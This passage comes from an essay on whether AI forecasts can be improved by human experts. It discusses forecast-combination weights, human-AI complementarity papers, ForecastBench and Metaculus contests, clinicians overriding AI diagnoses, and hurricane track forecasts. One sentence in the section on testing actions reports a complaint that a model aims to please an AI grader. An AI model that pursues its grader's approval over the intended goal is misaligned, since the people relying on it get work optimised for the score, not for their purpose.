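| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.7 | −0.18 | 0.93 | 7% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the expert still gets a weight of about 0.11, although the expert's error variance is four times the AI's. The weight in the last row is negative because the expert shares the AI's errors and exaggerates them, so when the expert's estimate is above the AI's, the truth tends to be below both. A statistician with both sets of records could use this pattern to improve on the AI's estimates, so the AI would be inefficient relative to the statistician. It would not be inefficient relative to an expert who trusted their own estimate, because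 that expert would correct the AI in the wrong direction.

In 1973, Granger and Newbold called a forecast "conditionally efficient" with respect to another if the best combination of the two gives the other zero weight. They wanted economists' models to meet this standard against simple statistical forecasts, because they considered greater accuracy alone too weak a test.

A positive weight doesn't always mean that the second forecaster has information the first lacks. Clements describes two trend lines used to forecast the output of the gas, electricity and water sector from 1950 to 1965. The exponential trend had a total squared error of 84.4 and the straight line 263.3, yet combining the two with a weight of 0.16 on the straight line reduced the total to 78.8. This helped because the exponential trend tended to be too high and the straight line too low. Adjusting the exponential forecasts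 for their own average past error reduced the total further, to 77.0. Once both forecasts were adjusted this way, the best weight on the straight line was negative.

Testers should therefore check whether a constant correction to the AI's forecasts would improve them as much as the experts' marks do. In the 70% example it would not, because the forecasts are already right on average.

### When a human–AI team can win

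The formula assumes that somebody knows the right weights. In practice, an expert usually sees the AI's answer and decides how much to trust it. Several papers from 2026 prove when this can produce complementarity, meaning that the team does better than either the human or the AI alone.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) consider yes-or-no decisions such as diagnoses. They assume that the team keeps any answer on which the human and the AI agree. When the AI is more accurate than the human, the team beats both if and only if the human is right more often than wrong when overruling the AI, because each override either corrects an AI error or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

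They checked this against seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was simulated in five of the studies. In four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the team of clinician and AI did not beat the AI alone in any of those. In the one study where the team came close, clinicians looking for inflammatory lesions kept their own answer over the AI's 686 times and were right 336 times, just under half. The team beat the AI in the other three studies, where the clinicians alone had been slightly more accurate than the AI.

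This test is less sensitive than the one for probabilities, because a team can fail to beat an AI that is not epistemically efficient. If an AI states 95% confidence in a group of yes-or-no answers but gets only 60% of them right, experts who foresee the overconfidence would still lose accuracy by reversing the answers. Similarly, distrusting a model on anatomy didn't help a user who knew less anatomy than the model.

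Such failures also occur because people misuse what they know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) proves that the benefit of showing an AI's advice to a human equals the value of the new information in it minus a penalty for using it badly. The same algebra applies when a human reviews an AI's answer, so the reviewer improves on the AI only if the value of what the reviewer knows exceeds the loss from mistakes in combining it with that answer.

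A second opinion can add a lot of information. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, but flags from both raise it to 83.1% if they rely on separate evidence. If both read the same X-ray, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and a doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will be overconfident.

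Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds that the more evidence the AI and the person share, the better the AI must be before it helps a person who makes this mistake, and the sooner the AI alone beats the two working together. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone will eventually beat the human-AI team. That could happen while experts still have useful information, so an AI that beats the team is not necessarily efficient.

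*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) gives an example involving videos of faces. The AI's predictions captured about 65% of the information value available for the task. People's decisions captured about 15% when they worked alone and only 30% when they saw the AI's predictions. Even so, people working alone made better use of one feature of the videos than the AI did.

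An automatic rule for combining the answers might avoid the misuse, but it has limits too. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated probabilities into a yes or no will in some situations do worse than the less accurate party, unless it practically always defers to the same one. The result still allows one approach with a guarantee, in which one party catches the other's "obvious" errors. A program could instead send each question to whichever party is more likely to answer it correctly. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the program must then identify the questions on which the human is better, and in general it can't do this perfectly if the human relies on information the program doesn't have.

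Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a single cut-off for how correlated the two parties' errors can be under rules that use each party's answer and confidence. When both have accuracy a, the highest workable correlation under their formula is a² / (1 − a). This is 0.5 at 50% accuracy but exceeds 1, the highest possible correlation, once accuracy is above about 62%. Guo and colleagues limit the formula to accuracy near chance, so it is of little use for experts and leading models. They also write that near-perfect forecasters need almost uncorrelated errors, which the formula doesn't imply.

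Measured correlations between AI and human errors vary widely. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared GPT-5, a model from 2025, with human forecasters and found a correlation of 0.22 for predictions of social-science experiments and 0.96 for questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. The second figure is hard to interpret because the human forecasts there had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the error from always answering 50%.

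### Testing actions instead of estimates

Instrumental efficiency needs a different test, because it depends on whether an expert can find a better action than the AI's. When an expert thinks of a plan that seems better than the one the AI has chosen, testers can try both and compare the results. According to Arbital, if the AI is efficient, either the expert's plan has an unexpected flaw or the AI's plan will work unexpectedly well.

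The testers first decide on the goal and how to measure success. The AI chooses an action, the expert proposes an alternative before seeing any result, and the testers compare the outcomes. With software, they can try both actions on copies of the same program. With a patient or a business, they usually can't try both, so they have to choose one at random each time the AI and the expert disagree.

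Trying both plans on each disputed case gives stronger evidence than trying each plan on different cases. Suppose the AI's plan succeeds in 60 of 100 disputed cases and the expert's in 70 of another 100. The difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. Now suppose the testers try both plans on the same 100 cases and get the same totals, with both plans succeeding in 52 cases, only the AI's in 8 and only the expert's in 18. If the plans were equally good, the expert's would have about a 4% chance of winning at least 18 of the 26 cases where just one plan succeeded.

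An expert who wins such a test has shown that the AI is not instrumentally efficient for the goal the testers chose. The AI may have been pursuing a slightly different goal, as in the complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra aims to please an AI grader. If the expert suggests an alternative in only a few cases, the result applies only to those cases, and the AI could still be better than the expert at nearly everything else.

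### Ways the test can mislead

Almost any forecaster can look biased in hindsight. Suppose an AI correctly gives a 70% chance to each of 1,000 events, divided evenly into 20 topics. By chance alone, there would typically be one topic in which only about 58% of the events occurred. A reviewer looking at the results afterwards could easily invent a reason why the AI would be overconfident about that topic. Testers should therefore date the experts' marks, to show that they were made before the outcomes were known, and keep the marks that turned out to be wrong.

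Testing many experts at once creates a similar problem. If 20 experts with no special insight each take the test at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, requiring each expert to reach 0.25%. The 8-point gap in the worked example has a probability of about 0.7%, so it would be convincing if a panel had produced a single set of marks, but not if it came from the best of 20 experts. The testers could also pick the best expert on the first batch and test only that person on the second.

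A small test will usually miss a small bias. With 200 marked forecasts of 70%, a test would detect a true bias of 8 points about four times in five, but a bias of 3 points only about one time in four. Detecting the 3-point bias as reliably as the 8-point one would take nearly 1,500 marked forecasts. If 138 of the 200 events had occurred (69%), the experts would have failed to show any bias, but the result would still be compatible with a bias of about 7 points. These figures assume the outcomes are independent. If 60 of the marked questions depend on the same election, one surprise could decide the result.

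A test can also detect a bias that is too small to matter. The economist Elliott points out that researchers may conclude from estimated weights that they could exploit correlations between forecasts, then find that doing so barely improves accuracy.

In 2026, the hardest problem to avoid is that experts use AI themselves. If an expert starts from the AI's forecast and adjusts it at random, the expert's errors equal the AI's plus noise, so the best combination of the two forecasts gives the expert's zero weight. The AI would then seem efficient even if the expert, working alone, would have added useful information. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that people's errors were more similar to a model's when they had AI help. Testers can reduce the problem by collecting each expert's own forecast before showing them the AI's. They could also let the experts use a different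 AI system, but they would then be testing one system against experts assisted by another.

### Whether the threshold matters

In a comment under the Arbital article, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that efficiency is necessary for almost nothing of interest. He was responding to Yudkowsky's claim that corporations are not superintelligences because they are not efficient. Christiano thinks people who worry about superintelligence usually mean systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and that little changes abruptly when such systems become smarter in every way. He adds that assuming they are already smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier.

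Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is very plausible given enough cognitive power, and that market prices and game-playing programs make it easy to understand. The concept also gives a short answer to people who predict that a highly capable AI will pursue a goal by a worse method than one a human can already think of. Yudkowsky conceded that people often assume efficiency when their conclusion needs much less, but argued that an AI that is efficient in no domain isn't relevant, because it couldn't even play superhuman chess.

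The combination formula supports Christiano's view that nothing changes abruptly. As the correlation in the table rises from 0 to 0.5, the benefit of consulting the expert shrinks steadily from 20% to zero, so an AI just short of the threshold is almost the same as one that has reached it. Yudkowsky's last claim also seems too strong if the comparison is with experts. The AI in the table has half the expert's typical error, which would make it very useful, but it is efficient only when the correlation is exactly 0.5.

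Most of Yudkowsky's reply concerns how to reason about far more capable systems, and Christiano's objection largely doesn't affect that use of the idea. For a hospital deciding whether to pay for a second reading of its scans, how much experts can correct the AI matters more than whether they can correct it at all. If a second reading costs more than the errors it would prevent, the hospital has no reason to buy it, even if the experts can predict some of the AI's mistakes.

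## Forecasting contests between people and AI systems

Contests to forecast real events are the cleanest available test of whether an AI system has caught up with experts. The answers don't exist when the forecasts are submitted, so neither side can have memorised them or looked them up. Both sides state probabilities, which are scored with a formula after the event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls this the ideal way to evaluate a forecasting system, though it can take months.

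The quicker method is to ask about past events and hide the outcomes. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found this hard to do reliably, because an AI system that searches the news may find articles written after the date it is supposed to be forecasting from.

The contests compare the accuracy of people and AI systems. A full test of efficiency would require showing experts an AI system's forecasts and asking which ones were too high or too low, and none of the contests has done this.

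### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which regularly adds questions about future events. A program generates half of them, the "dataset questions", from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, the "market questions", come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or forecast them.

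The human forecasters are superforecasters, people who have consistently forecast better than large crowds, and they took part only once. Dominus (2026) counts 39 of them, who all made their forecasts on 21 July 2024. This count comes from *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post that analyses the contest's public data. AI systems have been answering other questions since then, so a fair comparison must account for each question's difficulty.

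The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that each forecaster's adjusted score is their Brier score minus the question's difficulty. For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. For a dataset question, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from how all the forecasters did. If the market gave an event an 80% chance and it happened, the difficulty is 0.2² = 0.04. Someone who said 90% has a Brier score of 0.01 and an adjusted score of −0.03, which means they beat the market.

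The public leaderboard converts the average adjusted score, s, into an index:

(1 − √(s + C)) × 100

where C is the average difficulty of the questions. On this scale, as Epoch AI describes it, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model turn them into a final answer. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

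A high p-value means that the data don't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that accuracy is equal. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, because the margins of error overlap so much. It also warns that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecast. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test because they often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data. Parity also came sooner than the institute had expected. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, which introduced the index, included a trend line that reached parity in May 2027, with a range from April 2026 to May 2028.

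### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. The company added that some "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions.

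Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the main point about the baseline in its caveats. It is unclear which side the old baseline favours. Superforecasters may have improved since 2024, partly by using AI. But the adjustment gives them the same margin over market prices that they had in 2024, and prices may be harder to beat now.

Good Judgment's most recent evidence on that point is *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), which compares its forecasters with Polymarket's prices but includes no AI system. It reports Brier scores of 0.086 for the forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 US Senate races, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. The forecasters were more confident than the market about the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three won. But a single national swing could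 explain all three results, so the 16 races amount to far fewer independent tests.

The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It does not appear to have published any results by early December.

### The score for repeating the market price

ForecastBench's main contest gives entrants the market price when they answer a market question, so an entrant can get a respectable score by repeating the price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the contest gave it. The superforecasters also saw the market price, and one of them wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

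Dominus proposes marking a "copier line" on the leaderboard at the score a forecaster would get by repeating the market price. Only a score above that line shows that a forecaster has added anything. The table gives the index for market questions in August 2026.

| | Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Repeating the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
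| Repeating the price shown to entrants, ten days older | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |

The last two rows come from running the same models on the same questions with and without the price in the prompt. The models did little better than always guessing 50% when they weren't given the price, and even when they were, they did worse than using the price itself as the forecast.

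Dominus then tested every entry with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The correction required a p-value below 0.05 / 527, or about 0.0001. The closest were Cassi, at 0.004, and the superforecasters, at 0.017.

Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had already singled them out. The argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the contest's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it topped the leaderboard. Picking the winner and then testing it on mostly the same results makes its p-value look better than it should.

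The post also understates how hard the market was to beat. It says the 442 entries did worse than the price they were shown, but the test's adjusted scores compare them with the newer price from the day forecasts were due. That price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the older one. On the public leaderboard, 239 of 273 entries are at or below the line for the newer price, and 204 are at or below the line for the older one. The fairer line depends on the entrant, because a system that can search the web may be able to find the current price, while one that relies on its prompt has only the old one.

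Other sources confirm much of this pseudonymous post. The institute says it uses the market's Brier score as the difficulty and gives entrants the market forecast. The formula above, with the post's values of s = −0.0173 and C = 0.0769, gives the superforecasters 75.6, which matches the leaderboard. The post's figures for April also match those in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The count of 442 is Dominus's own calculation, though the data and code are public.

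The best AI systems improved quickly between April and August. In April, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system scored 75.8, just below the 76.3 for repeating the newer price. By August, Cassi's system was more than four points above that baseline. The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points over the same period, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the questions in the pool had become harder on average.

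### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest called FutureEval that avoids two of these problems. It collects new human forecasts for each comparison and hides them from the AI systems, or "bots". The human team has ten "Pros", whom Metaculus chooses for their records on the site. They have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another.

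In spring 2026, Metaculus gave 99 questions to both sides, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. It picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared ones couldn't affect the choice. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The bots' head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

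where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 75%, the bots score 100 × ln 0.8, or about −22. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
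| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The score for the second quarter of 2025 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By spring 2026 the gap was about 1%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros' lead that summer was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The interval in the last row, calculated from that p-value, is consistent with a modest lead for either side.

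In spring, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the average scores were almost level because the bots won by larger margins. A team can win more questions without forecasting better. For example, if events of a certain kind happen 90% of the time, and the bots forecast 90% while the Pros forecast 95%, the Pros win nine questions out of ten by about 5 points and lose the tenth by about 69, so the bots come out ahead on average.

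Individual Pros still do very well. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together in spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. Wilson reports that four Pros finished above every bot in summer, when Pros took six of the top ten places. These individual rankings depend more on luck than the team scores do.

The leading bots do more than pass a question to a chatbot. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which give a language model some news and a standard prompt. Until 2026, at least one Metaculus bot finished in the top ten every season, but in spring 2026 the best came 18th. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

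People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, on 20 August. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches. The autumn Cup ends on 1 January 2027.

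### Whether human forecasts still improve the AI's

If experts have information that the best AI system lacks, combining their forecasts with the system's should improve accuracy. None of these organisers appears to have published results from such a combination for the leading systems of 2026. Equal accuracy does not show whether experts have information the system lacks, because equally accurate forecasters can make different mistakes.

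The Pros and the bots made different forecasts. The confidence interval for spring implies that the head-to-head scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points, which is the difference between forecasting 60% and 72%. The standard deviation was about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025, so the two teams seem to have become closer in their individual forecasts as well as in overall performance.

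The published scores allow a rough estimate of how well a combination of the bots' and Pros' forecasts would have done. Because the scores are logarithmic, the average of two different forecasts always scores better than the midpoint of their separate scores. For example, if the bots gave 40% and the Pros 80% to an event that happened, the average forecast is 60%, while the midpoint of their scores corresponds to a forecast of about 57%. In spring, the midpoint was 0.6 points above the bots' score, so averaging in the Pros' forecasts would have improved the bots' score by at least that much. The size of the disagreements suggests a total improvement of up to about 1 point per question.

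That would be a small gain, equivalent to giving the actual outcome 1% more probability. The average would probably still have done slightly worse than the Pros alone. The gain also depends on the Pros' narrow lead that season, which may have been luck. If the Pros were really 2 points worse than the bots, a simple average would have hurt the bots' score, though giving the Pros less weight might still have helped. Reliably detecting a gain of 1 point would take about 500 shared questions, five times as many as there were in spring.

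Adding more forecasts to a team can lower its score. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while a team of the ten best scored −0.26.

In 2025, Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater combined an AI system's forecasts with a largely human forecast, the prices on a busy prediction market. On 1,610 questions, the AI system was slightly less accurate than the market, but the combination was more accurate than either alone. They present this as evidence that the AI added something to the market's forecasts. It also means that the market added something to the AI's.

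That system was therefore not efficient relative to someone who could see the market price. The events had already happened, so the AI's searches may have turned up some information about the outcomes, but this would have made the market price look less useful to the AI. However, the result is over a year old, and a market price combines the views of many traders, some of whom may use AI, so the result can't show whether a particular group of experts could improve on Cassi's system today.

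### Biases with a known direction

If an AI system's errors follow a pattern, an expert can correct its forecast without knowing much about the event. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge too much. When the true chance of an event is 85%, a model may give 60%, and when the outcome is certain, it may give 95% to allow for something unexpected. They suspect that training models on human feedback causes this.

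A language model's forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. A simple correction is to push every forecast away from 50%, for example by squaring the odds. A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 2.25 to 1, or 69%. A forecast of 90% becomes 99%. Alur and colleagues use a formula of this kind, called Platt scaling, as the last step in their system. A language model on its own may therefore be inefficient relative to anyone who knows about this tendency, but a system with the correction built in need not be.

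A system that relies on market prices may repeat the market's errors. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as accurately as the market did, and referred to market prices in its explanations. Before the September 2025 meeting, Good Judgment's superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the AI system's forecast was at one point below 90%. The Fed cut rates. If superforecasters can tell when the market is too cautious, as the company says they consistently have on these decisions, they can also predict the direction of such a system's errors. One meeting is weak evidence for that, especially since Good Judgment chose the example and sells superforecasters' predictions.

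People and AI systems may share a bias when they forecast AI itself. Alexander writes that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems by the end of the year. These are seven famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who had noticed the pattern could have raised the forecast. But some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think the bias is real, and the surprises all come from one fast-moving field, so they are not many independent tests.

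### Questions the contests leave out

Most questions in these contests are about whether something will happen soon, but decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if a particular party won the next election. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute expects results from a new test within months.

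Causal questions are harder still. If voters turn to the opposition because the economy is already bad, a bad economy will tend to follow an opposition victory even if the victory does no harm. A forecaster could get the conditional probability right and still mislead someone who wants to know what effect the victory would have. Real elections can't settle what that effect is, because nobody can rerun one with a different winner.

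Alexander reports that the institute is trying to avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to find the decision's true effect, which they can compare with an AI system's forecast. A system's forecasting accuracy in the game may not carry over to politics or economics, but the difference in accuracy between its ordinary and causal forecasts might.

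## Expert overrides of AI predictions

The forecasting contests score people and AI systems separately. At work, an expert more often sees the AI's prediction first and then decides whether to change it. An expert who overrides the prediction believes that the AI is wrong in this case and that their own answer is better.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (g = −0.23). Combinations tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better. Results varied widely between experiments. Many of the AI systems were simple classifiers, and most of the experiments predate today's leading language models,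 as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*.

The same researchers have since used AI agents to repeat the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Humans and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have misread some studies.

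Chance explains only a little of the deficit of 0.35 standard deviations, by influencing whether people or the AI are counted as better. If the two were equally good and each average came from 50 observations, the higher average would overstate the true one by about 0.08 standard deviations.

### Beating unaided experts is not improving on the AI

People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but someone could also do that by copying every answer from a better AI, without adding anything. In the experiments that allow the AI and the people to be compared, the gain was largest where the AI was stronger. Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether people improved on it.

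In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight sleep specialists marked brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings, with and without an AI system. The AI alone and the specialists with AI both did significantly better than the specialists alone. This supports giving specialists the AI, but it doesn't show that specialists improve on the AI's own results. The scoring also favoured the AI, because it used the same clinical standard the AI was trained on. If a specialist overrode the AI because they rightly disagreed with that standard, the override would have counted as a mistake.

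How people and an AI divide the work may matter more than whether people review the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and the AI handled different parts of a task. Those experiments may have differed in other ways too, so they treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis to test.

### How an expert can spot errors and still lose accuracy

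Campagner and colleagues' rule implies that overriding yes-or-no answers raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose an AI reads 100 scans and gets 80 right. A doctor then reverses 20 of its answers, of which 8 were wrong and 12 were right. The number of right answers falls to 76, even though 40% of the answers the doctor reversed were wrong, twice the AI's overall error rate of 20% (a lift of 2).

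Suppose the doctor felt sure about 8 of the 20 overrides, and 6 of those 8 were right. Overriding the AI in only those 8 cases would have raised the score to 84, but an average over all 20 doesn't show this.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for a similar calculation on real judgments. It reanalyses ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments. Dermatologists looked for skin cancer, and experts and non-experts looked for lesions during colonoscopies. In the other datasets, people judged online reviews, faked videos, news headlines and the chance that someone would be rearrested.

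Across the datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. People's first answers disagreed with the AI when it was right in 21% of all cases, and when it was wrong in 13%. After seeing the AI's advice, people kept their own answer in 66% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 80% of those where it was wrong. They therefore wrongly overrode the AI in 13.9% of all cases (0.21 × 0.66) and rightly overrode it in 10.4% (0.13 × 0.80).

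Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which one person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong.

| | People see the AI's advice | Another person breaks ties |
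|---|---|---|
| Wrong overrides, share of all cases | 13.9% | 6.1% |
| Right overrides, share of all cases | 10.4% | 6.1% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 43% | 50% |
| Change from the AI's own accuracy | −3.5 points | about 0 |

These figures are rough because they combine rounded averages and assume that people who agreed with the AI at first didn't change their minds. The published difference between the two procedures is 4.45 points rather than 3.5. The effect also varied, and in some datasets people with advice did better than the AI alone.

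The overrides in the middle column resemble the imaginary doctor's. Of these overrides, 43% were on AI errors, compared with the 23% expected by chance, but they still lowered accuracy. Breaking ties separately did better than giving advice in all ten datasets, mostly because it prevented wrong overrides. People corrected fewer of the AI's errors this way, and the result was about as accurate as the AI alone.

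Separate judgments would help more if people and the AI made unrelated mistakes. If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and all errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

h² + 2h(1 − h)a

because either both people are right, or one is and the AI agrees with that one. The figures above imply that people alone were right about 69% of the time, which would give an accuracy of 81%. The estimate of about 77% is lower because people tend to struggle with the cases that the AI gets wrong. Even with independent errors, two such people would stop improving on an AI once it was right more than 83% of the time.

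The procedure also needs an extra person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues simulated it by pairing people's recorded answers, so no clinic has yet shown that it works with real patients.

Doctors can override AI predictions well only while they can still do the task themselves. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of procedures done without AI before AI assistance became routine, and in 22.4% afterward. Critics replied that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, so the drop may not reflect a loss of skill.

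### Overrides whose outcome nobody sees

The rearrest dataset comes from an experiment in which participants made predictions but did not decide whether to release anyone. Records of judges' real decisions would be closer to the question, but they are harder to score. A simple count of outcomes can check overrides where a judge released someone whose risk score was high. It cannot check overrides where a judge detained someone despite a recommendation to release, because nobody can learn what that person would have done while free.

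Lending and hiring data have the same gap. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers can partly fill the gap by comparing decision-makers who handle similar applications but differ in how often they approve them. This works best when applications reach them more or less at random.

Weather forecasts don't have this problem, because a hurricane takes the same path whatever the forecaster wrote.

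### Hurricane forecasters and DeepMind's model

Every six hours during a storm, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center issue an official forecast of its track and wind speed. They consult many computer models, and in 2025 they first used AI models in real time.

According to the centre's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the official track forecasts for 2025 beat every model except Google DeepMind's. DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead in the Atlantic, and more accurate from 48 to 120 hours ahead in the eastern Pacific. The gap grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% five days ahead.

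The 2025 comparison uses versions of the models' predictions adjusted to be ready before the official forecast, although some AI models' predictions did not arrive reliably that year. Whenever the official track differed from an available DeepMind track, the forecasters were in effect overriding DeepMind's prediction. At the lead times where DeepMind was more accurate, these overrides made the official forecast worse on average.

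Forecasters would have struggled to improve on DeepMind's model in two recent storms. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, as Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. A forecaster who had moved the AI's track towards those early forecasts would have made it worse. For Hurricane Melissa in 2025, the official forecast four days before landfall was only 11 nautical miles off, yet figures from NOAA, the centre's parent agency, show that DeepMind's track forecasts for that storm were as accurate as the official ones or slightly more accurate.

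The forecasters may still know something the model lacks. By the combination formula, a less accurate forecast can improve a more accurate one if their errors differ enough, but none of these reports tests a combination of the forecasters' predictions and the model's.

The forecasters want their forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. A model's track can swing back and forth between runs, and Lowry explains that the centre accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials use them to order evacuations. An override that adds a few miles of error may be the right choice for that purpose. It would count against the forecasters in a test of accuracy, but not in a test of instrumental efficiency that used their own goal.

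Forecasters have done better on wind speed. Their 2025 forecasts for the Atlantic were about as accurate as DeepMind's overall, and more accurate at 12 and 96 hours. They were also better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Cangialosi and colleagues score these forecasts as

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

and the official forecasts scored higher than the real-time models on storms from 2023 to 2025 that intensified rapidly. Most of that period came before the centre used DeepMind's model, so this is weak evidence that forecasters can still beat it.

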